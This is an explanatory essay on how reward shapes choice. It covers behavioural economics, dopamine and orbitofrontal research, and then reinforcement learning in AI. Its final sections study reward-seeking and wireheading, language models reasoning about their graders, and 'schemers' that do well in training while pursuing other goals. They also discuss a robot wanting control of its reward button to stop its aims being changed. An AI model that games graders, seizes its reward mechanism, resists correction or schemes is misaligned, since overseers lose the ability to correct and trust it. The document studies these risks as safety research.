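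Resource rationality predicts fewer errors when a problem becomes easier, as happened when Conlisk described the gambles in stages. It also suggests that people should be more careful when more is at stake, but real payoffs did not reduce preference reversals in Grether and Plott's experiment. A defender can answer that the stakes were too small to justify more thought. To make resource rationality refutable, researchers have to measure or limit the effort of thinking beforehand. Otherwise they can explain any error by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much effort.

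In 2024 Ryan Oprea tested whether people misprice gambles because of the risk or because the value is hard to calculate. He asked people to price both gambles and "mirrors", which were described in the same complicated way but paid the gamble's average value for certain. People made similar errors with both, which suggests that much of the apparent distortion in how people weigh probabilities comes from the difficulty of the calculation. In 2025 Daniel Banki and colleagues replied that most participants had made mistakes on comprehension questions, and that those who had made none mostly priced the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern for gambles. If they are right, the experiment supports prospect theory.

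### Preferences constructed on the spot

Lichtenstein and Slovic's findings led many psychologists to conclude that people often have no ranking of gambles until asked for one, and that the ranking they then construct depends on the question. In one experiment that supports this, students chose between the bets in 49 pairs and also priced each bet. They chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34 percent of the time otherwise. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The amount they could win affected which bet they priced higher but not which they chose. One student said he had used "two different models" and saw no need to change either.

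Consistent choices in the budget experiments don't rule out this view, because a person who made up her preferences as she went along could settle on a rule in the first round and apply it for the rest of the session. A stronger test would have her divide the same budgets again a month later in a different format, such as typing numbers instead of clicking on a line. If she divided them in nearly the same way, it would be hard to argue that she had constructed her preferences from scratch each time.

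The general claim that preferences depend on the situation is almost impossible to refute, because it doesn't specify which changes matter. Lichtenstein and Slovic made a much more specific prediction before their experiments. They expected that people who chose a bet with a high chance of a small win would often put a higher price on a bet with a low chance of a large win. The prediction would have failed if the opposite reversal had been equally common.

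## Learning experiments and brain recordings

Consistent choices can't show whether someone estimates values or follows a simple rule, so evidence that people maximize reward by computing values has to come from the process behind the choices. Researchers have looked for it in how people and animals learn from feedback and in what their neurons do while they learn.

### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

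The best-known evidence comes from neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. Their firing resembles a quantity in temporal-difference learning, the method that corrects each prediction of reward with a later one. This quantity is the *reward prediction error*, and Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, give the formula:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

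V(now) is the reward the learner expected from this point on, r is the reward it just got, V(next) is what it expects from the next step on, and γ is the discount factor. The learner then adds αδ to V(now), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and 8 drops of juice always follow. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, a monkey that starts with no expectations has these errors:

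| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| After many trials | 8 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 8 | −8 |

On the first trial the monkey expects no juice and gets 8 drops, so its prediction for the light rises by half of that, to 4. On the second trial the light raises the amount of juice the monkey expects from 0 to 4 drops, and the juice exceeds the prediction by only 4.

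In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in the pattern predicted by a learning rule from computer science. Unexpected juice sets off a burst of firing. Once a cue reliably predicts the juice, the burst follows the cue instead, and the juice has no effect on firing. If the juice then fails to arrive, firing drops below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The match is impressive because computer scientists had devised the rule before anyone compared it with these recordings.

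Naoshige Uchida's laboratory later found that inhibitory neurons near the dopamine neurons in mice fire according to how much reward the mouse expects. When the researchers manipulated these neurons, they found that the inhibition subtracts from the dopamine response, as the formula subtracts V(now). The formula fits mice less closely than monkeys, because mouse dopamine neurons usually still respond somewhat to a reward the mouse should fully expect. Bech and colleagues suggest this may be because mice judge time less precisely or had less training.

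Experiments with artificial stimulation are good evidence that dopamine signals shape behavior. Mice spend more time in places where researchers stimulate their dopamine neurons, and they learn to press a lever that delivers the stimulation. Some keep pressing even when each press also shocks their feet. It is as hard to tell whether the mice want the stimulation as it was with the woman who kept turning up the electrode in her thalamus.

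A prediction error requires a prediction of reward, but the prediction can be about the situation as a whole rather than about each action. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes a standard algorithm, the actor-critic, that works this way. The critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation. The actor has a tendency to take each action, which it raises after a positive error and lowers after a negative one. In the paper's example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the actor's tendencies end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor reliably takes one of the best actions, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first. Dopamine neurons could therefore signal perfect prediction errors in an animal that never compares the values of its options.

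Some human behavior fits this picture. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which option in one pair won money more often and which option in another pair lost money less often. When later asked to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, people tended to choose the losing one, as if they remembered only that it had been the right choice in its pair. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned what to choose rather than what each option was worth. But someone who stored each option's value relative to its pair's average would make the same mistake. The result is therefore stronger evidence against people valuing all options on a single scale than against their storing values at all.

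### Learning from reward with memory and habit

If people store a value for each action, failure should lower that value and make them less likely to repeat the action. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) tested this on seven datasets with 594 people, including children as young as eight and patients with schizophrenia.

In six of the datasets, people saw one picture at a time, such as a cat or an elephant, and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, and the computer always told them truthfully whether they had pressed it. Each block had a new set of two to six pictures (up to five in the study that included children), and each picture came up 10 to 15 times. People were soon close to perfect with two pictures but improved gradually with six.

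The standard model explains the difference with two processes. Working memory, which briefly holds a small amount of information, learns the correct key for a picture in one try but can't keep track of six pictures. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but it is slower to learn a value for each key with each picture.

Collins used repeated errors to study what the slow process learns, because a habit of pressing the right key would also raise the share of correct answers. Suppose key 2 is correct for the cat, and someone has already tried key 1 twice and key 3 never. If she makes another mistake, a process that learned from her failures would push her toward key 3. For every mistake, Collins counted how many times the person had already made that mistake and how many times they had made the other one.

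With few pictures, people mostly avoided repeating their earlier mistakes. With six, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had sets of that size. In two datasets it reversed late in the larger blocks, where people tended to repeat the mistake they had already made more often. Carelessness can't explain this, because enough carelessness to produce the pattern would have made people much less accurate overall.

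The standard model predicts that people will keep avoiding old mistakes even with six pictures. Collins tried a version in which the slow process did not learn from failures at all, but it still predicted more avoidance than people showed, because working memory contributes a little even when it is overloaded. Some other process must have been making people more likely to repeat their mistakes.

The model that fit best in all six datasets replaced the value learner with a habit:

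Value learning: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Habit: H ← H + α(1 − H)

Here r is 1 for a correct press and 0 for a wrong one. Q and H both start at 1/3, since one key in three is correct. With α = 0.3, a wrong press lowers Q from 0.33 to 0.23 but raises H from 0.33 to 0.53. The habit process strengthens whatever the person just did, as if every press had been correct.

Alone, this process can only strengthen whatever habits someone happens to form, and working memory can handle only a few pictures, but the two work well together. If memory and luck lead someone to the right key seven times out of ten, the habit of pressing that key is strengthened seven times, and the habits of pressing the two wrong keys are strengthened three times in total. Habit then favors the right key even when memory fails.

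Collins simulated this with a choice between two options that were rewarded with different probabilities. A program with only the habit process performed at chance, however much better one option was. When a crude memory of each option's last outcome guided half of the choices, the habit came to favor the better option, much as a value learner would. Most experiments on reward learning offer only two options, so participants can make only one kind of mistake, and researchers can't compare it with others. A value-learning model can fit such data well, and give a precise estimate of the learning rate, even when a different process produced the data.

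Memory plus habit again fit best in the seventh dataset, though it included just 34 people. The correct key earned positive feedback only 92 or 77 percent of the time, depending on the block, which gave people a reason to average rewards over time that they may not have had when feedback was always truthful.

These results are consistent with people estimating values as they learn. In the model, working memory keeps a number for each key, moves it toward the latest outcome, and nearly always favors the key with the highest number. This is close to computed maximization while the memory lasts. The habit in the best-fitting version may also have depended on reward, since the model allowed a failure to strengthen it less than a success did. But Collins found no sign of a slow, lasting store of values that go down after failures.

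That store may still exist. A model with all three processes reproduced the pattern of errors, although the extra process didn't improve the fit enough to justify its added complexity. In other experiments, researchers tested people long after learning, when working memory could no longer help, and the results agreed with the usual account of reinforcement learning. Collins accepts that value learning might be easier to detect in other tasks.

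### Dopamine signals for actions and neutral cues

A habit process of this kind needs something in the brain that strengthens an action regardless of its outcome. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a candidate in mice. The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and went left or right for a reward depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. The researchers recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine.

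In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward prediction errors. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site and barely responded to reward. The movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same movement after the same sound the time before, and it grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Making rewards larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the signal.

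Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal as an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after high tones nine times out of ten, going left again produces an error of about 0.1 (1 − 0.9). The term 1 − H in Collins's habit rule has the same form.

Recordings alone couldn't show that this signal contributes to learning, so the researchers intervened. Mice learned more slowly, and never became as accurate, if the researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum before training or removed only the dopamine neurons that project to it. In other mice, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release there as the mouse made its choice, on trials where the tones favored one side. Over the session, these mice developed a bias toward that side. The stimulation didn't bias the choice on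 the trial itself, and it had no effect when it came with the outcome instead. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received it. The signal strengthened a link between sound and movement without being pleasant or directly triggering the movement.

Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted choices once a mouse got more than about 65 percent right. In the researchers' simulations, a controller that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it repeated its own random choices. One that learned from reward did master it, and the two together learned faster. The trained mouse's behavior thus results from past reward, but at the moment of choice it may depend more on repetition than on any estimate of value. The evidence for a handover from the reward-based controller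 to the other is weaker than the evidence from the interventions, because in the simulations the handover depends on assuming that the reward-based links fade with time. The same region also responds to threats, and nobody yet knows how it keeps the two kinds of signal separate.

Dopamine also responds to errors in predicting events unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played rats pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, without giving them food. At first, each cue triggered a peak of dopamine. The peaks shrank with repetition, but faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they couldn't.

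To test whether the rats had simply grown used to B and D, Costa and colleagues reversed the order in a second group. The response to B and D returned as soon as they came first. In a third group, the researchers swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response to B and D rose again, though more slowly, which suggests that the rats had learned which cue to expect. When the researchers later paired B with food in the original group, dopamine at the same sites also showed ordinary reward prediction errors.

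Costa and colleagues argue against the idea that new cues have value because they carry information. If that were the reason, they say, the response to A and C should have grown with training, as the response to B did once it predicted food, but it didn't. Their recordings are correlational, but earlier experiments showed that blocking or triggering dopamine activity affects how well rats learn such pairs.

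A dopamine signal that fits the reward formula may therefore be part of a broader signal about failed predictions. This makes dopamine weaker evidence that rats estimate value, but it doesn't show that they ignore value. After rats learned that B predicted food, they also went to the food port more for A than for C, although A had never been paired with food. They apparently inferred that A leads to food through B, which looks more like estimating a future reward than repeating a habit. Yet their dopamine responses to A and C didn't differ.

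### The dispute over value in the orbitofrontal cortex

Neuroeconomists have looked for values mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just behind the eyes. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices. If it is as likely to choose one drop of the first as two drops of the second, the first must be worth twice as much to it. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) describe three groups of neurons in this region. One group's firing varies with the value of a particular offer, another's with which juice the monkey chooses, and the third's with the value of whatever it chooses. A circuit that compared values would need these kinds of inputs and outputs.

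Hayden and Niv argue that brains don't normally represent value, in the sense of a number that gives an item's worth on one scale for all goods. A good offer also draws attention and calls for a more vigorous movement, so a neuron that responds to attention or vigor will seem to track value. A neuron that responds only to what the item is can seem to track value too. If it responded to three foods in a random order of strength, its response would rise or fall steadily with their value in two of the six possible orders. In recordings, some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises and others fire less, but most show no relation to it.

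The signals also often depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret these responses as the result of a comparison, whereas values should be inputs to it. The neurons might instead be adjusting their limited range of firing to the rewards available. Some studies have also found responses that stay stable when the alternatives change.

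Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. A monkey would see two symbols together, each signaling 0.1 ml of juice, in a combination it has never seen. If its neurons respond as they do to a different symbol that signals 0.2 ml, they can't just be identifying a familiar picture. To Hayden and Niv's knowledge, nobody had run this test. But a neuron that tracked only the volume of juice would also pass, so a full test would have to combine different juices.

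Brains can also choose without calculating an overall value for each option. People hunting for an apartment could compare rents first and consider location only if the rents are similar. When experimenters let people decide what information to uncover, people do tend to compare options one feature at a time rather than examine each option in full. A swarm of bees picks a nest site without any bee knowing the site's overall value. Each scout checks three or four of about 20 relevant features, judges them poorly, and recruits other bees if the site seems good enough. Someone who recorded the scouts' signals would still find that they correlate with site quality.

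Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's group has looked for causal evidence. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) showed monkeys two juice offers in turn and electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex during one of them. Currents of 25 microamperes or more biased the monkeys' choices, which the group attributes to changes in the values of the offers. At 125 microamperes, stimulation during the second offer also made choices more erratic, but a current that strong might have affected nearby nerve fibers.

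The 2022 experiment therefore used only 5 to 15 microamperes. This current had little effect during the first offer. During the second, when the monkeys could compare the two offers, their choices became more erratic, but the average exchange rate between the juices stayed the same. The monkeys didn't respond more slowly, fail more trials or repeat their last choice more often. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison of values without changing the values themselves. They also note that no causal evidence had confirmed the rival accounts, including those in which values aren't compared at all.

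This is a good answer to the objection that orbitofrontal activity merely accompanies choice, but a weaker one to Hayden and Niv's main claim, because noise during the second offer could make choices erratic in the same way even if the region compared the juices feature by feature or held a learned preference for each pair of offers.

Experiments that switch the region off have produced conflicting results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), also from Padoa-Schioppa's group, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues had mice choose between water and sugar water, with smells indicating the amounts. When they silenced the lateral part of the orbital cortex in seven mice, the exchange rate between the drinks shifted erratically from session to session and the choices became noisier. Most of the mice fell back on habits such as favoring one side, repeating their last choice or, sometimes,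 switching from it.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, got the opposite result. Six rats chose between different numbers of flavored food pellets by touching symbols on a screen. Silencing the medial orbitofrontal cortex changed the exchange rate between flavors by only 0.3 percent, in an experiment that could have detected a shift of about 10 percent, and did not make the choices noisier. The silencing clearly worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behavior in another task. The laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral part of the region during the same choice task, also without effect.

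The studies differed in species, rewards and training, so the conflict has several possible explanations. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, suggest that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for options whose value they have experienced directly. On their view, it represents the structure of a task, which lets an animal predict outcomes it hasn't experienced. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews evidence on both sides. Monkeys with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring food, but those with damage to its central part often fail to adjust their choices when the food's value changes. After eating their fill of a favorite food, they tend to go on choosing the object that brings it, while healthy monkeys switch.

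Padoa-Schioppa replies that the values animals use in choosing needn't be the values they use in learning, so evidence about learning doesn't count against the theory. That is reasonable for a task in which the animals have stopped learning. But it also narrows the theory, because the dopamine evidence for learned values then no longer supports its account of economic choice.

### What recordings, models and interventions can establish

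Recordings can show that a brain region contains information about value, but not that the animal uses it. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, point out that signals related to value turn up all over the brain, even in areas that process vision, where they may serve to direct attention. The same problem arises with information about location in the hippocampus, where neurons fire according to where a rat is even in tasks that the rat can perform without a hippocampus.

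Fitting models to choices can show that one proposed process predicts behavior better than another, but it compares only the processes that researchers thought to include. A model combining working memory and value learning had beaten simpler models in many datasets before Collins tried replacing the value learner with a habit. Choices on pictures with two wrong answers distinguished these two models, which made opposite predictions about them. Another model might predict behavior better still.

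Interventions can show that a region's activity affects choice, but not what that activity represents. Taking away a chess player's glasses would make her play worse, although the glasses don't evaluate positions. A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because another part of the brain may do the same work. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), several regions besides the orbitofrontal cortex carry signals of subjective value, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, striatum and thalamus, and manipulating them changes animals' decisions. The rats' unchanged choices are therefore evidence against the idea that values are compared only in the orbitofrontal cortex, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the brain computes values and chooses the highest.

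A more demanding experiment would combine these methods. Suppose researchers found neurons whose firing rose by a fixed amount for each extra drop of one juice. They could artificially raise the firing by that amount while offering the juice against many alternatives, including some the monkey had never seen paired with it. If the neurons carry a value that the monkey compares with the values of the alternatives, its choices should shift every time as if the offer contained one more drop. Neurons that only directed attention, or that stored which option to choose in each familiar pair, would not be expected to produce the same shift across all the alternatives.

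### The limits of simple tasks

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks in which an animal or person chooses among the same few options hundreds of times and gets feedback within seconds. Gardner's rats chose among the same six flavors over about eight weeks of testing, and a monkey in the juice experiments made about 400 choices in a session. This much repetition makes it easy for habits to form, and it may also teach an animal to compare two juices on a single scale of value when it otherwise wouldn't. Better controls don't solve this problem. Hayden and Niv note that ruling out every alternative explanation can make a task so convoluted that it no longer resembles anything the animal does naturally.

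The engineer with the distant job offer had never faced that choice before, so she couldn't have had a habit of refusing it or a value for the job learned through dopamine signals. She could have imagined life in each job and weighed the two, compared the jobs on one point at a time, or applied a rule about not leaving town. An experiment on such choices would have to use options that people know about but have never tried, and record which facts they look up, and in what order, before they decide.

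## What reward does to a network during training

Engineers write a network's learning rule, so they know exactly what reward does in it, whereas neuroscientists have to infer a brain's learning rule from recordings and choices. In one common family of methods, reward only scales the changes that training makes to the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. A network can therefore learn to get high reward without representing reward, let alone having it as a goal.

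### One step of training

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy directly. Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and then collects a return of G. The simplest method changes each weight w as follows:

w ← w + α × G × ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂w

Here α is the learning rate and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave the action. The last factor measures how much a small increase in w would raise the logarithm of that probability. The update therefore makes the action more likely in that state if the return is positive and less likely if it is negative.

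For example, a cleaning robot that sees a piece of trash can either bin it or drive past. Its policy has one weight, w, and its chance of binning the trash is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so at w = 0 the chance is 50 percent. For this policy, the last factor in the formula is 1 − p when the robot bins the trash and −p when it drives past. Suppose the robot bins the trash, and its owner presses a button that delivers a reward of 2. With α = 1,

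w ← 0 + 1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1

and p rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A reward of 4 would have raised p to 0.88, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing.

The reward of 2 is used only in the update. The policy turns a camera image into a probability. If someone disconnected the button after training, the robot would go on binning trash just as often. Some designers give a network its past rewards as an input, but the method doesn't require this.

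### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people had confused what reward does with what a trained agent wants. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste releases reward in her brain. A reward optimizer would take the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Because this definition depends on an agent's choices, an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

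Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake, and that we shouldn't think of reward as a utility function, because its role is to change the network. For example, designers sometimes reward intermediate steps just to speed up learning, without valuing those steps in themselves. In 2023 Turner limited the essay's claims to *model-free* policy gradient methods, in which designers don't build in a model that predicts the consequences of actions.

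He argues that the effect of reward depends on what is active in the network when it arrives. If the diner was thinking that the pizza shop is nearby and that her friends are fun, reward strengthens those thoughts. If she was thinking that pizza would activate her reward circuitry, reward strengthens that thought, and she becomes a little more like a reward optimizer.

The same thing happens if we give the robot two inputs, one for trash in view and one for blue walls, each with a weight that starts at 0. The robot bins trash in a blue room and gets a reward of 2. Both inputs are active, so both weights rise to 1. The robot now bins trash 88 percent of the time in blue rooms and 73 percent in white ones. Nothing in the network represents reward, so there is no weight on reward to increase. Turner uses blue walls to ask why anyone would expect a network early in training to connect its task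 with reward rather than with anything else present.

More varied training can remove the link to blue walls. Suppose the robot reaches for the floor in a blue room with no trash and gets a reward of −2. The weight on blue walls falls from 1 to about 0.46, and the weight on trash stays the same. With enough variety, only cues that reliably accompany reward keep their influence.

This is also the basis of a serious objection that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in reply to Turner. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favor the first approach. Lukas Finnveden added that small differences between the task and the reward are enough for this to happen. If people score an AI's answers, for example, the AI can almost always do slightly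 better by considering which answer they will score highest.

Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favors reaching red objects as much as getting reward. This is right when the match is perfect, but Finnveden argues that it seldom is. Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, replied that training can still favor a policy that earns slightly less reward, for example because many training methods penalize large weights. The argument from the update rule therefore refutes the idea that reward becomes an agent's goal by definition, but it can't establish how often reward does become the goal.

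### Selection for wireheading

Leo Gao, another AI researcher, agrees that a trained policy need not have reward as its goal but denies that this makes wireheading unlikely. A real robot's reward is a number stored in a chip, which is part of the world the robot can act on. The possible policies with the highest reward overwrite that number, and Gao expects a sufficiently powerful training algorithm to find one. That policy might aim for a high number in one memory register without having any concept of reward.

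But policy gradients can strengthen only what an agent has done. Suppose the robot could press its own button for a reward of 100, but has a one-in-a-million chance of trying this at each step. Until it does, that reward has no effect on its weights. Under the simple rule above, a single press would make pressing almost certain the next time. Practical algorithms make smaller changes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might produce, explains that a common technique limits the change in an action's probability to about 20 percent per training step. With that limit, one accidental press would raise the chance to only about 1.2 in a million.

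Proofs that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. If such proofs applied to people, he says, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

Gao replies that a training algorithm could use its own model of the world to choose which policies to try, rather than finding them only by accident. He thinks the human reward system is too simple to do this, so it can't lead people to electrodes they have never tried. It can, however, change what someone wants once she has taken an addictive drug.

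Turner also expects many capable agents to refuse to press the button. A robot that cares about clearing trash and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of clearing trash. This argument assumes that the robot already plans ahead and has a fairly stable aim. Quintin Pope, who developed many of these ideas with Turner, adds that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its aims. So if an AI system seized control of its reward mechanism, that would not show that it wanted reward.

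### Agents that plan with a learned model of reward

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, designers give the agent a model that predicts the results of its actions, along with learned estimates of how much reward will follow. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it maximizes estimated reward by design. This does not necessarily mean that reward is its goal.

Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the planner in the agents he discusses can't use the true reward function to evaluate a plan it is only imagining. It relies instead on learned ratings of the things in its world model, which work like desires. A separate, much simpler process corrects these ratings. If the agent rated an outcome 10 and the reward was −5, that process lowers the ratings of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

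The agent mostly thinks about things like food, friends or stubbed toes, so most ratings apply to those. Some could apply to the reward signal itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, the desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, the desire for reward and nothing else. He suggests that almost everyone has at most the weak drive.

The reward signal may get little credit because of when the agent learns about it. A child discovers that candy predicts a reward of 10, and her rating of candy rises to 10. Years later, she learns that a signal in her brain comes with the same reward. By then the prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0, so her rating of the signal does not rise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Credit may also go mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, which would favor the sight of candy over the signal that follows it.

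Jacob Cannell disagreed with Turner's essay, arguing that an agent that can foresee how rewards will change it can also foresee the rewards, and will pursue them. Turner answered that people recognized vices as traps, and avoided some of them, long before anyone knew about reward circuits.

Which of them is right about a given agent depends on what the agent's reward model has learned to predict. If the robot's model predicts reward from the amount of trash in the bin, it gives a low rating to a plan to press the button, but if it predicts the number the button will send, it rates the same plan highly. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, both models fit its experience equally well.

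### Shard theory

Turner and Pope developed *shard theory*, a more general account of how reward produces values, largely to explain human values. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. The theory assumes that the detailed wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next, and that fairly simple inborn circuits deliver reward.

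Suppose one of these circuits delivers reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. She picks up a juice pouch and sips from it. *Credit assignment*, the process that determines which recent thoughts and actions a reward strengthens, makes her more likely to reach for a pouch she can see. Once she can keep track of things she can't see, she may turn around to get juice behind her, and reward strengthens that action too. Together, these tendencies make up a juice shard. Rewards for company and play produce other shards in the same way.

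When the baby begins to plan, several shards are often active at once. Turner and Pope compare their interaction to bidding. The juice shard bids for plans that are expected to lead to juice and perhaps against plans that aren't, while a shard formed by friendly faces bids for staying with an adult. A baby who keeps switching between the two gets neither juice nor company, so reward reinforces ways of settling the conflict on a single plan.

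According to the theory, the juice shard steers the baby toward juice rather than reward because the baby was thinking about juice when the reward arrived. An adult who loves juice and understands her brain would refuse an electrode in her sugar circuit, because she can predict that she would drink less juice with it. The theory uses this to explain why few people want to wirehead.

Shard theory also predicts that a shard will have the most influence in situations like the ones that formed it. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Turner and Pope attribute this to people having been rewarded mostly for helping others face to face. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Turner and Pope explain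 this obedience by a history of reward for obeying parents and teachers.

Shard theory rules out influences that no earlier reward could have produced. It predicts, for example, that people won't become timid near tall sunflowers or unusually deferential around chihuahuas. But almost any theory of learning would make the same prediction, so the absence of these effects is weak evidence for shard theory.

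The theory can explain a great deal about people after the fact. Nobody has a full record of a person's rewards, so a defender can nearly always suppose that the rewards needed for an explanation occurred. When a reader asked how romantic jealousy could develop from simple rewards, Turner said he didn't know, then suggested imitation or painful experiences of being left alone. When another pointed out that political attitudes are partly heritable, he answered that genes might affect how a brain learns without specifying what it comes to value, as they presumably do for mathematical ability. Both answers are plausible, but they make it harder to say what would count against the theory. The theory also lacks a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one.

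Networks allow a fairer test because engineers can record every reward a network receives. A researcher could use that record to predict which situations will trigger which influences, then change the situation while keeping the possible rewards the same. Turner has since looked for shards in a network that solves mazes.

Even if shards exist, they may not last. Defenders of the theory expect shards that plan ahead to gain influence over the others. For example, a health shard might keep someone away from candy stores, so that reward no longer strengthens her candy shard. If the health shard eventually became dominant, she might seem to maximize health rather than reward.

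### Language models that already know about reward

In 2022 Turner was mostly thinking of agents that knew nothing before reinforcement learning began. He argued that reward-seeking could become such an agent's main motive only if it took hold early, before the agent knew what reward was. Language models are different because they first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about reinforcement learning.

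In December 2025 Turner conceded that this argument fails for language models. They already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may be thinking about reward when they receive it, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. He added that models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs pursue reward, and may do the same. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a reward optimizer.

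Suppose the cleaning robot has one more input, which is active whenever it expects its owner to approve. If the robot learns 50 tasks, the weight on trash increases only when it deals with trash, but the weight on expected approval can increase in all 50.

*Physics of RL* (2026) models this idea mathematically. It divides a language model's attempts at each task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and what the model learns on one task partly carries over to others. The reasoning counts as reward-seeking whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

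Suppose a language model reasons about the grader (whatever scores its output) in 10 percent of its attempts at a task. It succeeds in 60 percent of those attempts and 40 percent of the others. We can give each of these tendencies its own weight, like the robot's w. On average, the policy gradient then increases the weight for reasoning about the grader at a rate of

0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.018

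and the weight for succeeding without such reasoning at a rate of

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216

The second rate is 12 times as high because the model gets far more practice at the ordinary approach. That approach catches up while reasoning about the grader is still rare.

Suppose there are 50 such tasks, and that reasoning about the grader transfers fully between them while skill at the tasks doesn't transfer at all. The rate for reasoning about the grader rises to 50 × 0.018 = 0.9, while the rate for the ordinary approach stays at 0.216. Reasoning about the grader then takes over before the ordinary approach can catch up.

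In the *Physics of RL* simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the variety of tasks increased. This held under less extreme conditions than in the example, as long as reasoning about reward gave better results on average from the start and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did. More tasks could make up for a lower initial chance of such reasoning, and each tenfold drop in that chance multiplied the number of tasks required by roughly the same factor.

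The essay's conclusion depends largely on these conditions, which it doesn't measure in a real language model. It also makes the unrealistic assumption that getting better at a task the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. A programmer who is trying to please an examiner still has to know how to program. Correcting this would make reward-seeking more likely to win. On the other hand, readers pointed out that the essay leaves out the training it takes to learn to reason about reward, which may not be worthwhile if such reasoning adds little to ordinary skill. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in language models that researchers have deliberately made prone to reason about reward.

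### Different motives, same behavior in training

Even a language model that reasons about its grader may ultimately aim for something other than reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a family of *fitness-seekers*, models that aim for reward or for something closely tied to it that also helps them do well in training. A model might seek reward for the whole *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward, or only the return that follows its current action. Or it might seek to be deployed, and so gain influence, even if that means giving up reward now.

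When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, the first two aims lead to the same behavior if there is no discounting, because the return for every action then equals the reward for the episode. A *schemer*, which seeks influence to serve some long-term goal, could do equally well in training. So could a model with a mixture of narrower drives, which might never think about reward at all.

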